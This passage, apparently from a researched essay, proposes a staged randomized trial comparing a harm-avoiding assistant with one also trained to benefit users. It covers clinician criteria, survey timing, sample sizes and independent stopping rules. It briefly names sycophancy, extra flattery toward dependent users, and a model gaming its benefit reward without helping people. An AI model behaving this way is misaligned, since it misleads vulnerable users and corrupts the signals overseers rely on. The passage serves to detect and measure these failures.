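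Clinicians' criteria are probably the best starting point for narrow benefits such as better sleep, as long as a reply can't make up for a serious omission by scoring easy points. The user's stated goal can then determine which benefits to pursue. Immediate ratings are useful for finding replies that annoy people, but they are a poor measure of benefit. Letting people pick their preferred assistant doesn't solve this. Ibrahim and colleagues found that offering a choice of neutral, challenging and sycophantic versions did not reduce people's preference for sycophancy.

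Later surveys are too slow and noisy to score individual replies, but they are well suited to checking a finished model, as long as the developer keeps them out of training. The damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed only on criteria that the researchers had held back, whereas OpenAI judged its update partly by the kind of rating it had trained on.

### A staged trial

A developer could compare an assistant that only avoids harm with one that is also trained to benefit users, with the reward for benefit capped. Both would use the same model and the same harm limit. The second assistant could offer help once per topic, and people who accept would get check-ins. The developer could run the test in stages so that few people are exposed to a version that turns out to be harmful.

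In simulated conversations, clinicians would play users with ordinary problems as well as crises. Testers would also send identical messages with background notes that describe the user as dependent in one case and independent in the other. If the assistant were more flattering or more insistent with the dependent user, it would get more training. This test targets the failure that Williams and colleagues found and general benchmarks missed.

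In the pilot, about 1,000 adults would agree to research on how an assistant handles personal matters, but would not learn which version of it they had. The software would randomly assign each person to a version the first time they mentioned a relevant problem while asking for something else. With participants' consent, reviewers would read every conversation that included an offer.

The pilot would mainly measure uptake, which determines how large the next stage must be. If each person who accepts gains 0.2 SD, the trial needs complete answers from about 2,450 people per group at 40% uptake and about 9,800 at 20%. The government nudge trials suggest uptake could be only 2%. The trial would then need nearly a million people per group, and the developer should improve the offer before continuing.

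The main trial would need about 3,300 people per group, assuming 40% uptake and a quarter of people dropping out. The main outcome would be life satisfaction after six months, with everyone analysed in the group they were assigned to. The researchers would also measure sleep, drinking, depression, loneliness, time spent with other people and use of professional help. They would ask people who had made a major decision whether they regretted it.

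An outside team would run the surveys after one, three, six and twelve months, since mood gains from a warm assistant can fade within weeks. The assistant would never see the answers or mention the surveys, and the developer would not retrain either version during the trial.

If 2% of users lost 0.5 standard deviations (SD) each, the group's average would fall by only 0.01 SD, which a trial of this size could not detect. The researchers should use a questionnaire at the start to identify people who are very lonely or already rely heavily on AI, and recruit at least 100 of them per group. That would be enough to detect a loss of 0.5 SD in those people, even after some dropped out.

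A board independent of the company could stop the trial. It would pause the trial if the assistant withheld requested help, repeated an offer someone had refused or contacted anyone without permission. It would end the trial if suicide attempts or emergency psychiatric admissions were clearly more common with the bounded assistant, or if wellbeing at three months was at least 0.1 SD lower. With about 2,450 people answering in each group, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. A similar rule, with a larger threshold, would protect the lonely and heavily reliant users. The board would not stop the trial early for good results at one month, because the trial is meant to test whether the benefit lasts.

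If the bounded assistant improved life satisfaction at six months without making the at-risk users worse off, the developer could release it gradually, keeping a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users on the floor-only version. Each retraining could teach the model a new way to raise its benefit signal without helping users, and the developer would need that group as a comparison to detect this.
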